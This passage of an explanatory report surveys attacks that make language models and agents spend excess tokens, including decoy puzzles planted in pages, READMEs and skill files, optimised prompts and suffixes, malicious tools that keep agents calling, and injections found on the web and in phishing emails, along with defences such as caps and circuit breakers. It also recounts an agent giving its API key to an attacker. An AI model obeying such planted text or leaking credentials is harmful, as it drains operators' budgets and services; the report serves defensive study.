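The researchers also planted decoys in files that coding agents read, including the README that introduces a project, its source code, and skill files. The agents had to write small programs, such as a blackjack game, with 30 tasks for each type of file. As a pretext for solving the decoy, the planted text made a minor feature of the program, such as a colour or a shape, depend on the decoy's result.

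| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens, no attack | README | Source code | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 | 729 (3.9×) | 752 (4.0×) | 795 (4.3×) |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 | 319 (1.4×) | 253 (1.1×) | 622 (2.8×) |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 8,716 (12.1×) | 7,269 (10.1×) | 9,175 (12.7×) |

According to the paper's abstract, the increase for coding agents is up to 17 times, but the highest average in the paper's table is 12.7 times. All the finished programs passed their tests, so a developer who checked only the result would have noticed nothing wrong.

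Kumar and colleagues describe Claude Code as the most robust of the three because its reasoning increased least, but a poisoned skill file raised its other output from 2,495 to 10,545 tokens, more than a fourfold increase. Codex's rose from 2,657 to 9,929. These agents wrote additional files to solve the decoy, so much of the work appeared as program code instead of hidden reasoning. In one example, OpenCode also decided to write a program for the calculation because that seemed more reliable than doing it by hand. Dong and Lu saw agents do the same when a malicious skill demanded long lists of numbers. Writing programs saved tokens in that case, but the extra files written for the decoy used many tokens. A monitor for coding agents therefore needs to count all generated tokens.

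### Images

For the image tests, the researchers asked general questions, such as what one should know about apples, and attached a picture. They compared 15 plain pictures with 15 that had distracting features, including unusual art styles, charts, labels in several languages and comparisons with other objects. The distracting pictures increased reasoning 2.7-fold on Kimi K2.6 (from 1,400 to 3,800 tokens), 2.2-fold on GPT-5 and 1.5-fold on Sonnet 5.

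Whether this is an attack is debatable. A picture full of labels contains more information than a photograph of an apple, and a user who attaches such a picture may want the model to read the labels. Some replies used them, and one pointed out errors in the picture, so some of the extra reasoning was useful, unlike the reasoning spent on a Sudoku in an article about Mars.

### Defences

Kumar and colleagues tested several defences on MuSR: three guardrails (Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard), a filter that used GPT-4o to keep only passages relevant to the question, and a model that paraphrased the outside text.

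| Defence | Type of decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No attack | 540 | 60% |
| None | Context-agnostic | 3,710 | 100% |
| Any of the three guardrails | Context-agnostic | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Filtering | Context-agnostic | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Context-aware | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | Context-agnostic | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Context-aware | 820 | 40% |

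None of the guardrails flagged the attack. The researchers explain that it contains none of the usual warning signs, such as gibberish or a request that breaks a provider's rules.

The paper's text describes filtering as effective at removing decoys, but the table supports this only for context-aware decoys. With a context-agnostic decoy, reasoning stayed high and every answer was wrong, presumably because the filter kept the decoy and discarded the story. With a context-aware decoy, the filter removed the extra reasoning, but accuracy fell to 30 per cent in the table (40 per cent in the text). The context-aware decoy was designed to cause this drop, since removing it also removed evidence.

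Paraphrasing reduced reasoning to below its normal level in one case and left it 1.5 times higher in the other. It probably works by disturbing the exact details a calculation depends on. Filtering and paraphrasing both seem to reduce accuracy a lot, but the researchers did not report the model's accuracy on filtered or paraphrased clean stories, so some of the loss may come from the defence alone. The accuracy figures also look unreliable, because there is no obvious reason for a decoy to raise accuracy from 60 to 100 per cent.

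OpenAI lets developers set how much effort o1 puts into reasoning. The attack raised reasoning from 810 to 10,180 tokens at high effort, and from 350 to 4,940 at low effort. Low effort therefore halved the tokens used under attack, although the amplification factor was slightly higher, at 14 instead of 13. An operator would probably prefer low effort if the questions were easy enough, but the model would still solve the decoy.

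The researchers propose two further defences without testing them. The first sets the reasoning allowance from the user's question alone, before the model reads any outside text, so that a planted page cannot make an easy question look difficult. However, a short question can require a lot of reading and reasoning, such as whether a long contract allows early termination. The second uses a smaller model to monitor the reasoning for unrelated work. This should be effective against the attacks described here, because the reasoning contains the full solution to the decoy. But application developers cannot run such a monitor if their provider hides the reasoning.

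### Other ways of making a model reason for longer

Several attacks pursue the same goal without planting anything. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short puzzles that lead other models into very long reasoning. Testing a puzzle on a real model took between 23 and 191 seconds, and training this way would have slowed as the puzzles improved. So they trained a small network to predict reasoning length from an open model's internal state, with each prediction taking about 0.2 milliseconds.

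The best set of puzzles produced an average of 18,759 tokens per reply when sent as direct prompts to ten models. That is 16 times as many as the short factual questions the researchers used for comparison, and 4.4 times as many as the trick questions from SimpleBench. Liu and colleagues also report an amplification of 286.7 times, but they divide the number of tokens a puzzle produces by the puzzle's length, so the figure can't be compared with OverThink's factors. By the same measure, OverThink's 46-fold result on SQuAD would be about 15, and its 13-fold result on FreshQA would be just below 1 because the articles are so long.

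The training accounts for only part of the large token counts. Puzzles from a model with no special training already produced averages of up to 13,904 tokens, and problems from a 2024 mathematics competition averaged 11,926.

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for 20-token prompts that produce long output. Its program adjusts a small set of numbers, converts them into a prompt, sends it to the target model and measures the length of the reply. It then moves towards the numbers that gave the longest replies. With output limited to 4,096 tokens, the attack reached the limit on Gemini 2.5 Pro after a search costing about ten cents.

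The same paper reports that the attack can reduce a service's throughput to 1 per cent, though the researchers measured this on their own server, not a commercial provider's. In a separate test, they sent ten prompts a minute to a model with 8 billion parameters running on four older consumer graphics cards, and the memory ran out after 80 prompts. Limiting replies to 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. A limit of 128 tokens kept the server stable, but few users would accept such short answers.

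*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, by Si, Li and colleagues (2025), describes an attack that requires full access to the model. The attack adds ten tokens to the end of a mathematics question. These are optimised to make a long sample answer more likely, to encourage words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that start a new line of reasoning, and to discourage the tokens that end the reasoning or the reply. The attack made reasoning three to nine times longer on two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on one set of school problems rose from 70 to 92 per cent on one model and from 82 to 88 per cent on the other, so the extra reasoning was at least partly useful.

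Suffixes optimised on the Qwen version also lengthened o3-mini's reasoning from about 250 to 645 tokens, but they lengthened the full DeepSeek-R1's reasoning only from about 1,070 to 1,295. Suffixes optimised on the Llama version slightly shortened DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Si and colleagues suggest that suffixes transfer better between models that split text into tokens the same way.

CatAttack (Rajeev et al., 2025) adds an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about how much cats sleep, to a question. According to Kumar and colleagues, it more than triples the odds of a wrong answer. But Si and colleagues found that it had little effect on accuracy in their tests, and made reasoning only 1.2 to 1.5 times longer when the models always chose the most likely next token.

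| Attack | What the attacker needs | Main test | Result | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink | Content the model reads, and queries to the target or a similar model | Planted content | 1.4 to 46 times the reasoning tokens on the nine models | Mostly unchanged |
| ReasoningBomb | The internal state of an open model during training | Direct prompts | 18,759 tokens per reply | No separate question to answer |
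| ThinkTrap | Repeated queries to the target | Direct prompts | Up to the 4,096-token limit | No separate question to answer |
| Excessive Reasoning | Full access to a model | Suffix on a direct prompt | 3 to 9 times the reasoning tokens | Similar or better |
| CatAttack | Queries to a substitute model | Suffix on a direct prompt | 1.2 to 1.5 times the reasoning tokens in tests by Si and colleagues | Intended to be wrong |

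OverThink and ReasoningBomb each tested the other's method and found that it did poorly. In OverThink, Kumar and colleagues planted ReasoningBomb's puzzles in outside text for o1, and reasoning rose only from 920 to 1,100 tokens, compared with 13,500 for OverThink's own decoys. CatAttack raised it to 1,610, or 1.75 times the baseline, although OverThink reports 1.2. In ReasoningBomb, Liu and colleagues sent an early version of OverThink's decoys as direct prompts, which produced an average of 7,928 tokens, less than half as many as ReasoningBomb's puzzles. Results also varied widely between models, with 31,498 tokens on one and 58 on another.

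These results are consistent because the tests measured different things. A model given only a puzzle has no other task, whereas a model that finds the puzzle in an article can ignore it and answer the user, unless the surrounding text gives it a reason to solve the puzzle. A model's response to a direct prompt is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to planted content, and a long, difficult puzzle is not enough for an indirect attack.

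### Nerd sniping

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, which also described the "think less" attack, OpenAI researchers raised the possibility of "nerd sniping" a reasoning model, slang for distracting someone with a problem too interesting to leave alone. Longer reasoning generally made the models harder to manipulate, but among runs with the same reasoning setting, they found that attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5 per cent than in runs of median length.

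This suggests that unusually long reasoning can be a sign of trouble, but it does not show that the length made the model easier to manipulate. Some attack texts may be confusing, which could cause both long reasoning and a bad answer. Also, the experiment measured whether the attacker changed the model's answer, whereas OverThink tries to leave the answer unchanged. None of these studies tested whether a planted decoy makes a model more likely to obey a second, more dangerous instruction on the same page.

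### Is a decoy still prompt injection?

OverThink's context-agnostic decoys are clearly prompt injection, because they come with an instruction to solve the problem and adjust the answer. The images contain no such instruction, and a web page that only printed a Sudoku between two paragraphs wouldn't either.

A useful test for prompt injection is whether text that reaches the model as data makes it do work that the user's request does not call for. By that test, a decoy Sudoku that the model solves counts as injection even if it contains no command, but a chart that the model reads to answer a question about the chart does not. Defining injection as any data that changes what the model does would be too broad, because it would include an ordinary article whose contents change the answer. The attacker's intention distinguishes a planted Sudoku from one in a newspaper's puzzle section, but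 the model and the operator see the same text in both cases.

So far, the decoys without instructions have been the weakest. The images at most tripled the amount of reasoning, and Kumar and colleagues found that text decoys need a pretext to work well. A detector that recognised instructions reliably would stop many of the attacks that inflate reasoning more, though the three guardrails they tested did not. Context-aware decoys would be harder to catch, because they present much of the demand as a fact about the subject. TabooRAG's invented court orders got past an instruction filter in a similar way.

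A detector can also check whether a problem is relevant to the page it appears on. A reward calculation has no obvious place in an article about Mars, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a defence designed to find such mismatches could flag their attack. This defence would produce false alarms on textbooks, puzzle pages and programming tutorials, where laborious problems are normal. The system could reduce these by also comparing the problem with the user's question, since someone who asks for a newspaper's opening hours does not need the crossword solved.

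Another approach is to look for inflated reasoning instead of suspicious wording. The increase is easy to notice when o1 uses 7,150 reasoning tokens on a FreshQA question that normally takes 570, but the same decoy would be hard to detect in a task that normally takes between 5,000 and 15,000. Rerunning the request without the outside text is less conclusive here than for a missing answer, because a genuine contract or scientific paper also adds reasoning tokens. Reading the reasoning would usually show whether the model had been interpreting the contract or solving a decoy Sudoku.

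## Cost, quotas and spending limits

The billing contract determines who pays for an attack and whether it first appears as a larger bill, a used-up allowance or a slow service.

### Who bears the cost

| Arrangement | Who loses money | What can run out |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per token | The account holder | The account's budget |
| Flat subscription or free access | The company that offers it | The user's allowance, if the plan limits use |
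| Shared quota | Whoever pays for the account | Everyone's access until the quota resets |
| Self-hosted model | The operator, through electricity and hardware | Processor time and memory |

An attack doesn't raise the user's bill under the flat subscriptions that Kumar and colleagues describe, but it uses up part of the user's allowance if the plan limits use.

A quota limits how many tokens an account may use in a given period, and everyone on the account shares it. If a company's quota is 200,000 tokens a minute and a normal request uses 1,000, the company can serve 200 requests a minute. If a poisoned page adds 3,050 tokens to every request, the company can serve only 49. Requests beyond that fail or wait, including those from people working on unrelated tasks.

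In October 2026, cyber security agencies in Canada, the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance called "Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience". According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance uses "denial of tokens" for attacks that exhaust an organisation's token supply or trigger its rate limits, and "denial of wallet" for attacks on its budget. The same planted text can cause either, depending on which limit the victim reaches first.

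A company that runs a model on its own hardware has already paid for the machines and isn't billed per token, so an attack mainly takes up capacity. The tool attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* slowed other users' requests. It also increased the energy used per request by 100 to 560 times, according to *Stealthy Tool Chain Amplification*, Promptfoo's summary of that work.

### The price of a decoy

In the OverThink tests, a decoy raised GPT-5's reasoning on FreshQA questions from about 560 tokens to 3,610. At $10 per million output tokens, the extra 3,050 tokens cost about three cents:

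3,050 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.0305

Ten thousand such queries would cost an extra $305. The price of the model matters a great deal, as this table shows for the same 3,050 tokens:

| Price per million output tokens | Extra cost per query | Extra cost of 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| $0.60 (Mistral Small 4) | 0.2 cents | $18 |
| $10 | 3 cents | $305 |
| $270 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 82 cents | $8,235 |

The first and last rows assume that those models would spend as many tokens on the decoy as GPT-5 did, which nobody has tested.

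The attacker pays almost nothing to plant the decoy, but does not control how many people ask an assistant about that page. If assistants read the page ten times a day, it would take almost three years to reach 10,000 queries. To cause a large loss, the attacker therefore needs a popular page, many poisoned pages or an application that reads the same page automatically. A decoy also causes a larger loss in an agent than in a single reply, because the agent may read the page again at every later step.

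### Why long runs cost more

Because an agent rereads its whole context at every step, the cost of a run grows faster than its length. Suppose the first request contains *c* tokens and each step adds *t* tokens. The model reads *c* tokens on the first call, *c* + *t* on the second, *c* + 2*t* on the third, and so on. Over *N* calls, the total is:

*Nc* + *tN*(*N* − 1) / 2

The second part grows with the square of *N*. In the earlier example, with 4,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 more per step, 20 calls used 270,000 input tokens. Forty calls would use 940,000, and 100 calls would use 5.35 million. At GPT-5.5 Pro's input price of $60 per million, going from 20 calls to 100 would raise the cost about 20 times, from $16 to $321.

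The model's context window limits this growth. When the window is full, the software has to drop or shorten older material. After that, each call costs about the same, and the total cost grows in proportion to the number of calls.

The formula also shows why an attacker benefits from getting a long text into the context early. If the first tool call in a 20-call run returns 10,000 tokens of padding, the model reads them on each of the 19 remaining calls, which adds 190,000 tokens to the run. This happens even if the model doesn't follow any instructions in the padding.

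OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, describes a session in which the cost per turn rises from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by turn 100. The example comes from its 2026 guide to language model applications, as quoted by SC Media. If the cost rises steadily, the whole session costs about $25, so a few dozen sessions would cost hundreds of dollars, as OWASP warns. No single request looks large enough to trigger a rate limit.

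A 500-fold rise by turn 100 requires a very small first request, because each turn would have to add about five times as much text as that request contained. This can happen when someone types a short question into a bare model. An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of standing instructions would need a context of 10 million tokens for the same rise, which is more than most models accept. Its costs would start higher but rise by a much smaller factor.

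### What caching saves

Many providers offer a discount called prompt caching. They store the results of processing the start of a context and charge less if the next request begins with the same text. This suits agents well, because each request repeats the previous one and adds new text at the end.

With perfect caching and a 90 per cent discount on repeated text, the 20-call run above would cost the same as 47,700 full-price tokens instead of 270,000, and the 100-call run would cost the same as 627,700 instead of 5.35 million. The longer run would still cost 13 times as much as the shorter one.

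The actual savings from caching vary between services. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, ran the same kinds of short agent session on two services. On Mistral's service, the cache supplied 58 per cent of the input tokens and caching reduced the cost by 50 per cent. On Groq, which hosts open models, the cache supplied only 2 per cent of the input tokens and caching saved less than 1 per cent. Groq's discount on cached text was also smaller (50 per cent, compared with Mistral's 90), but the low share of cached tokens mattered more.

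### Persistent Billable State

Most of *Persistent Billable State* concerns attackers who exploit this repeated billing. Zhang and colleagues assume that the victim has already allowed the agent to use a remote tool and that the attacker controls what the tool returns, either because the tool is malicious or because the attacker has broken into it. In one example, the user asks for a report on data breaches and the agent calls a document search. The search returns a long list of partial matches with an instruction to look at page 2. When the agent requests page 2, page 1 is billed again along with it.

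The researchers tested six versions of the attack:

- Direct. The tool returns padding and asks for another call.
- Polymorphic. The format and length of the padding change each time, to avoid filters that look for repetition.
- Cross-tool. Each result sends the agent to a different tool.
- Stealth. The first few results are short, and later ones grow.
- Weaponised output. The tool asks the model to write long analyses, because output tokens usually cost more.
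- Adaptive. The tool increases the padding while the agent keeps calling, and tries to stay below any limit.

The experiment consisted of 243 sessions on six model families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. These are older models, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

The largest figure in the study is 14,293, which is easy to misread. It is the total input over a session divided by the input of the session's first call, not by the input of the same session without an attack. By this measure, even a harmless session scores well above 1 if it has several steps, and one harmless GPT-4o session reached 209. The medians for harmless and attacked sessions give a better idea of the attack's effect:

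| Model | Harmless | Direct attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 5,778 | 440 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35 | 107 | 331 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 40 | 119 |
| Mistral Large | 24 | 4,337 | 269 |
| Nemotron 120B | 55 | 3,600 | 1,426 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1 | 834 | 1,011 |

If the first calls were of similar size, the direct attack multiplied input by a factor of about 160 on GPT-4o and 3 on GPT-4o mini, and had no effect on Llama. Llama stopped within two turns in every direct attack, which kept the cost low, but the stealthy and adaptive attacks kept it running longer.

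The researchers could calculate the cost of 69 attacked sessions and nine harmless ones. The attacked sessions cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most, while the most expensive harmless session cost 2.5 cents. Direct attacks cost the most, averaging $1.43.

Most of this cost came from keeping the agent running. A separate test compared attacked and harmless sessions that all had four turns and four tool calls. The attacked sessions cost 0.88 to 1.31 times as much as the harmless ones, so padding alone makes little difference in a short session, though it would matter more in a long one.

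### Deleting or shortening old results

An agent's software could avoid repeated billing for old tool results by discarding them. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping all results, deleting earlier ones, and replacing earlier ones with short summaries of the facts. Ordinary code wrote the summaries, so they required no extra model calls. The test had 144 sessions, using 12 tasks of each of two kinds on two services.

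On tasks where the tools repeatedly added useless material, keeping everything cost 21 to 36 per cent more than the alternatives. On tasks that needed earlier results, the agents completed only two of 12 on each service when the software deleted those results. With summaries, they completed 10 on one service and 11 on the other.

Summaries therefore seem better than deletion, although the code that produced them was written with knowledge of which facts the task needed, and an ordinary application often doesn't have that information in advance. Summaries also change the text at the start of the next request, which can lose some of the caching discount.

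### Forcepoint's simulation

In September 2026 the security company Forcepoint simulated an attack on a research agent that was instructed to look into related topics. According to SC Media, a poisoned source returned a long list of related topics each time the agent used it, and the agent looked into them. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a cost of $10. With a limit on calls, a limit on how far it could follow one topic into another, and an automatic stop, it made one call at a cost of $0.02.

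In its simulation, Forcepoint set the price of a call at two cents and capped the number of calls at 500. The $10 total is the product of those two numbers, so it is not a measurement of what such an attack would cost. Jyotika Singh, who ran the simulation, said the cost could be orders of magnitude higher without the cap.

The number of calls can grow quickly. If every lookup returns five new topics and the agent looks up all of them, the first call leads to 5 more, then 25, 125 and 625. The total passes 500 in the fourth round of follow-up calls. A limit of two rounds would stop the agent after 31 calls.

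A simulation like this can show that the agent's software has no stopping rule of its own and that the added limits work as intended. It can't show how often a real agent would follow such a list, because the tool lookup was simulated. A model might stop after ten topics because it had enough material for its answer. The protected agent made only one call, which may make it less useful, since a research task seldom needs just one lookup.

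### Larger losses with other causes

The amounts measured in these experiments are small compared with some losses that companies have reported:

| Case | Cause | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a decoy | Planted text, in an experiment | 3 cents extra per query | One reply |
| *Persistent Billable State* | Malicious tool, in an experiment | Up to $3.40 | One session |
| Accounting agent | Accidental loop | About $50,000 | Less than an hour |
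| Three developers in Mexico | Stolen key | $82,000 | Two days |
| METR | Stolen key | About $600,000 in credits | Three weeks |
| Case described by Unit 42 | Stolen keys | Nearly $1 million | Not stated |

The accounting agent appears in a report by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, the agent entered a loop without any attacker, disrupted business transactions that were under way, and made more than 15,000 calls to expensive services. The calls averaged over four a second and more than $3 each. An agent that waits for a large model to reply between steps would struggle to work that fast, so this one probably made many calls at once, and some of the money may have gone on paid services other than a language model.

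In 2026, Sajjad Khan catalogued 63 accidental overruns like this one, and Zhang and colleagues cite the catalogue. These incidents show that agents can spend large sums when nothing stops them, but not that a planted document could cause the same behaviour.

The theft at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is well documented because METR (2026) published its own account. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server. A fault in the application disabled the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key and got it, then used credits worth about $600,000 over the next three weeks. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR did not lose that sum.

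METR gives several reasons why it failed to notice. Its staff were used to heavy use and to spurious error messages during large evaluations. Its dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had exceeded a rate limit. Because the credits were free, spending had no natural ceiling, and at the time nobody could set a limit on that type of key.

The other cases of theft are less well documented. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* relays a Reddit post by a developer who said Google had not offered to reduce the bill. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* relays the case of nearly $1 million from Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that criminals resell access through stolen keys. Okta, which sells login software, also mentions a loss of nearly $1 million, possibly the same case, and a software architect's $25,000 bill.

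Thieves can cause such losses because they choose how many requests to send and can send them continuously, whereas someone who plants a decoy has to wait for other people to send requests. Matching the accounting agent's $50,000 would take about 1.6 million poisoned queries at three cents each, or about 14,700 sessions at $3.40 each, the highest cost in *Persistent Billable State*. Companies are also more likely to publicise large losses than small ones, so the table is a poor guide to what a typical overrun costs.

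### Caps, circuit breakers and quotas

A budget cap stops a run when it reaches a fixed number of tokens, steps, tool calls or dollars. A circuit breaker stops it earlier if something looks abnormal, such as a sudden jump in context size. A per-user quota limits what one person can use in a day or month, so one user can't exhaust everyone's supply.

These limits work at different levels, and an operator needs more than one. A cap of 10 cents per session still allows 10,000 poisoned sessions to cost $1,000. A per-user quota does little when a popular page slightly increases the usage of thousands of users, because none of them exceeds their quota. A limit on the whole account stops both kinds of overspending, but only after the total has become large. Forcepoint recommends a hard spending limit on each API key, which would also have limited the losses from the thefts described above.

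Zhang and colleagues combined four checks that run before each new call to the model. At their moderate setting, the software stops a session if:

- the context exceeds 20,000 tokens in one turn or 50,000 over the session;
- the context grows by more than 10,000 tokens in one turn, or by more than 2,000 tokens and three times its original size;
- the agent makes more than five tool-using turns in a row, three calls in one turn or 15 calls in total;
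- the session costs more than 10 cents.

All three versions of these checks stopped all 41 recorded attacks replayed against them. The check on growth usually acted first, often on the second turn, and gave a false alarm in two of 1,050 harmless sessions. A plain limit of 20,000 tokens on the context gave no false alarms and also stopped the six attacks in a smaller comparison, but it acted later, after about 26 per cent of the attack's cost instead of 5 per cent.

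An attacker who knows the limits can keep the growth slow. Several test attacks did this, and each was stopped by one of the other checks. The highest cost was 10.5 cents, slightly above the cap, because the software can record a call's cost only after paying for it.

The researchers also searched the code in 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and related software, and found any such safeguard in only 71. They argue that limits belong in the agent's software, not in the servers it calls, so the low count does not show that agents lack limits.

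Someone also has to monitor spending. Singh observes that security teams rarely look at cloud bills and finance teams rarely look at how agents work. After the theft, METR added spending alerts to its keys where it could. An alert only helps if someone reads it and acts in time, which would have been difficult with the accounting agent that spent $50,000 within an hour.

### When a cap causes the outage

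One objection to spending limits is that they let an attacker turn a high bill into an outage. Suppose a shop's assistant answers 5,000 questions a day at a cent each, and the shop has set a limit of $100 a day. An attacker plants a decoy in a page that the assistant reads for every question, which adds three cents to the cost of each answer. The assistant reaches the limit after 2,500 questions and stops working around midday. Without the limit, the shop would have paid $200 and its customers would not have noticed the attack.

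Caps can also stop legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues tried the limit of five tool-using turns in a row on 60 longer harmless tasks, each needing eight to 12 steps, and it interrupted all of them. They then changed the rule to count a long run against the agent only if its context was also growing suspiciously. This removed those interruptions, but the 10-cent cap still stopped seven of the 60 tasks.

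The researchers then gave an agent more money as it made progress. The budget started at 10 cents and rose to 13 and then 16 cents when the software confirmed that the agent had reached certain milestones. The agent's own claims of progress did not count. With this budget, agents completed 22 of 24 harmless tasks, and the spending limit interrupted none. With a fixed budget of 10 cents, they completed 13, and the limit interrupted nine.

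The agents with the growing budget could also spend more, so the comparison doesn't show that checking progress caused the improvement. A fixed cap of 16 cents might have done as well on these tasks, although it would have given an attacker more to spend. The fixed cap's results also depended on caching. Agents completed nine of 12 tasks when another run had already filled the cache, but only four of 12 when they ran first and paid full price. Under a tight dollar cap, whether a task succeeds may therefore depend on whether an earlier run has filled the cache.

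The objection is strongest against a single cap on the whole service. If the shop limited each answer to 1,000 reasoning tokens, the decoy would add less than half a cent to each question, and the shop would stay under its daily limit. Questions that led the assistant to the poisoned page might go unanswered, but if the page was rarely used, this would affect only a few customers. The shop would also lose some legitimate answers that needed more than 1,000 reasoning tokens.

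A cap also gives the operator a known maximum loss and a clear sign that something is wrong. A small company may survive half a day without its assistant more easily than a bill of $82,000. For a hospital or a power company, an outage could be much worse than the bill, so the operator needs a plan for what happens after the system reaches the cap.

The five-nation guidance proposes such a plan. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies divide an organisation's uses of AI into three tiers. Cyber defence and incident response come first and have reserved capacity. Core business functions, such as compliance and policy analysis, come next, with monitoring. Routine work, such as drafting emails, comes last, and the organisation can slow it down when demand is high. The agencies acknowledge that reserved capacity costs extra.

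Reserved capacity protects the top tier from overuse elsewhere. If a poisoned page exhausts the allowance for drafting emails, the security team can still use its own. Reserved capacity offers less protection against text that the security team's tools read, much of which is malware, phishing emails and other material written by attackers. These tools need limits on each run as well as a separate allowance.

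The agencies also recommend spreading work across several providers, so that an organisation can switch during an outage. This helps when one provider's quota has run out. But if the software sends the same poisoned document to the second provider, the attack may continue there, since some of OverThink's decoys worked on models other than the ones they were designed for. The operator has to find and remove the document before switching, or at least run the affected requests without outside content.

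For critical infrastructure, the agencies advise keeping manual fallbacks ready in case AI becomes unavailable. Manual work uses no tokens, so a planted document can't push it over a cap, but staff have to know the procedure and have time to follow it. If an organisation has cut the staff who used to do the work by hand, there may be nobody able to take over when a cap stops its agents.

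## Where such content has been found or planted

Most of the evidence so far comes from laboratory experiments. In March and April 2026, three groups published searches for real injections on the web. Security companies have also found injections in phishing emails and malware, and defenders have begun planting similar text to stop hostile agents.

### Surveys of the web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They added results from two search engines that index internet-connected machines. Their program looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 31,206 matches. Two reviewers then removed tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss prompt injection, which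 left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About one in 124,000 of the Common Crawl pages contained an injection.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make AI bots reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
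| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

An injection can have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Disruption accounts for 58 per cent of all injections, but much of it only spoils the answer, as with the most common template, a request for random numbers (3,504 copies). Three of the ten most common templates come closer to the effects described in earlier sections: an instruction to stop with an error (1,181 copies), an instruction to repeat a fixed text forever (1,023), and a statement that the model has no permission to use the earlier content (326). Together these three make up 16 per cent of all injections, and rarer templates may add to that.

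The template with the request for endless repetition appears on 1,018 hosts, half of those affected, and 1,017 hosts send an injection in a header named X-LLM, which a browser receives before the page and does not display. Because these counts nearly match, one organisation or piece of software probably produced nearly all of the copies, so the number of hosts is a poor measure of how many people have decided to obstruct AI readers.

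Google published a study of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Gemini judge whether each one was out of place in its document, and checked the results by hand. They sorted what they found into pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search engine manipulation, deterrents against AI agents, data theft and destruction. Many deterrents are simply requests that AI systems stay away. One is meant to lure them to a second page that sends endless text, which could waste resources or cause a timeout. Limiting download size or time would prevent this.

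Google gives no counts for any category, so its study can't show what share of injections is meant to deter or stall AI readers. Google reports that malicious injections rose 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but this figure appears to cover only theft and destruction, because Google does not label the deterrents malicious.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes 12 cases and draws on the company's own monitoring data. The most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6 per cent), destroying data (14.2 per cent) and getting past an AI content moderator (9.5 per cent). Unit 42 gives no shares for less common aims, such as blocking scrapers or exhausting resources, but each can account for at most 9.5 per cent. Unit 42 also does not say how many pages the percentages describe.

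Unit 42 ranks the cases by the harm they would do if they worked:

| Aim | Severity |
|---|---|
| Keep bots from reading a page | Low |
| Make the model write a very long reply | Low |
| Make an assistant refuse to process a page, for instance by setting off its safety filters | Medium |
| Crash the machine that runs the agent | Critical |

An example of the second kind asks the model to repeat one word five million times. Gao and colleagues found that models mostly declined such requests or stopped early, which supports the low rank. The crash attempt contains a command that starts copies of a program until the computer has no capacity left. It would work only on an agent that can run commands and follows the instruction to run this one.

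All three surveys have gaps. Google and Khodayari et al. searched for known phrases, so they would miss a document like TabooRAG's invented court order, which contains no instruction. Common Crawl also omits most social media and, according to Google, sites that opt out of crawling. Both studies may therefore miss the site owners who object most strongly to AI readers.

### How often models obey text from real pages

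Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections from their collection on 13 models. They asked each model to summarise the page containing each injection, which they supplied in four formats: plain text, HTML code, the full server response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent.

Models followed injections most often when they received pages as plain text, at 3.9 per cent on average and 8 per cent for the smallest models. Most injections are hidden from human readers. A model that receives the HTML can often tell that the text was hidden, but stripping out the HTML removes that clue. The two closed models, one of them GPT-5.4, followed the injection in five of 800 runs.

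Another 654 runs ended in an error because the page was too long for the model's context window. Errors from ordinary page length were therefore eight times as common as summaries changed by an injection. The test counted each distinct injection once, regardless of how many copies exist on the web, so 1.6 per cent is not the success rate for a typical poisoned page.

### Phishing emails and malicious software

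In August 2025, the analyst Anurag described a phishing email warning recipients that their password was about to expire. Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* reports that the email also contained hidden prompts meant to confuse automated analysis. According to Red Hot Cyber, these were instructions to reason elaborately from many angles, which could distract an AI tool from the signs of phishing or delay its verdict.

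That describes what might happen without testing it on a real mail filter. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) also treats the injection as a possibility. Kumar and colleagues found that models tend to ignore a decoy problem unless the surrounding text gives them a reason to solve it, so a general request for more thought may have had little effect.

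A second email, sent in September 2025, instead contained hidden instructions for the scanner to classify the message as harmless, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. This is an attack on integrity, because the scanner would finish on time but give the attacker's answer.

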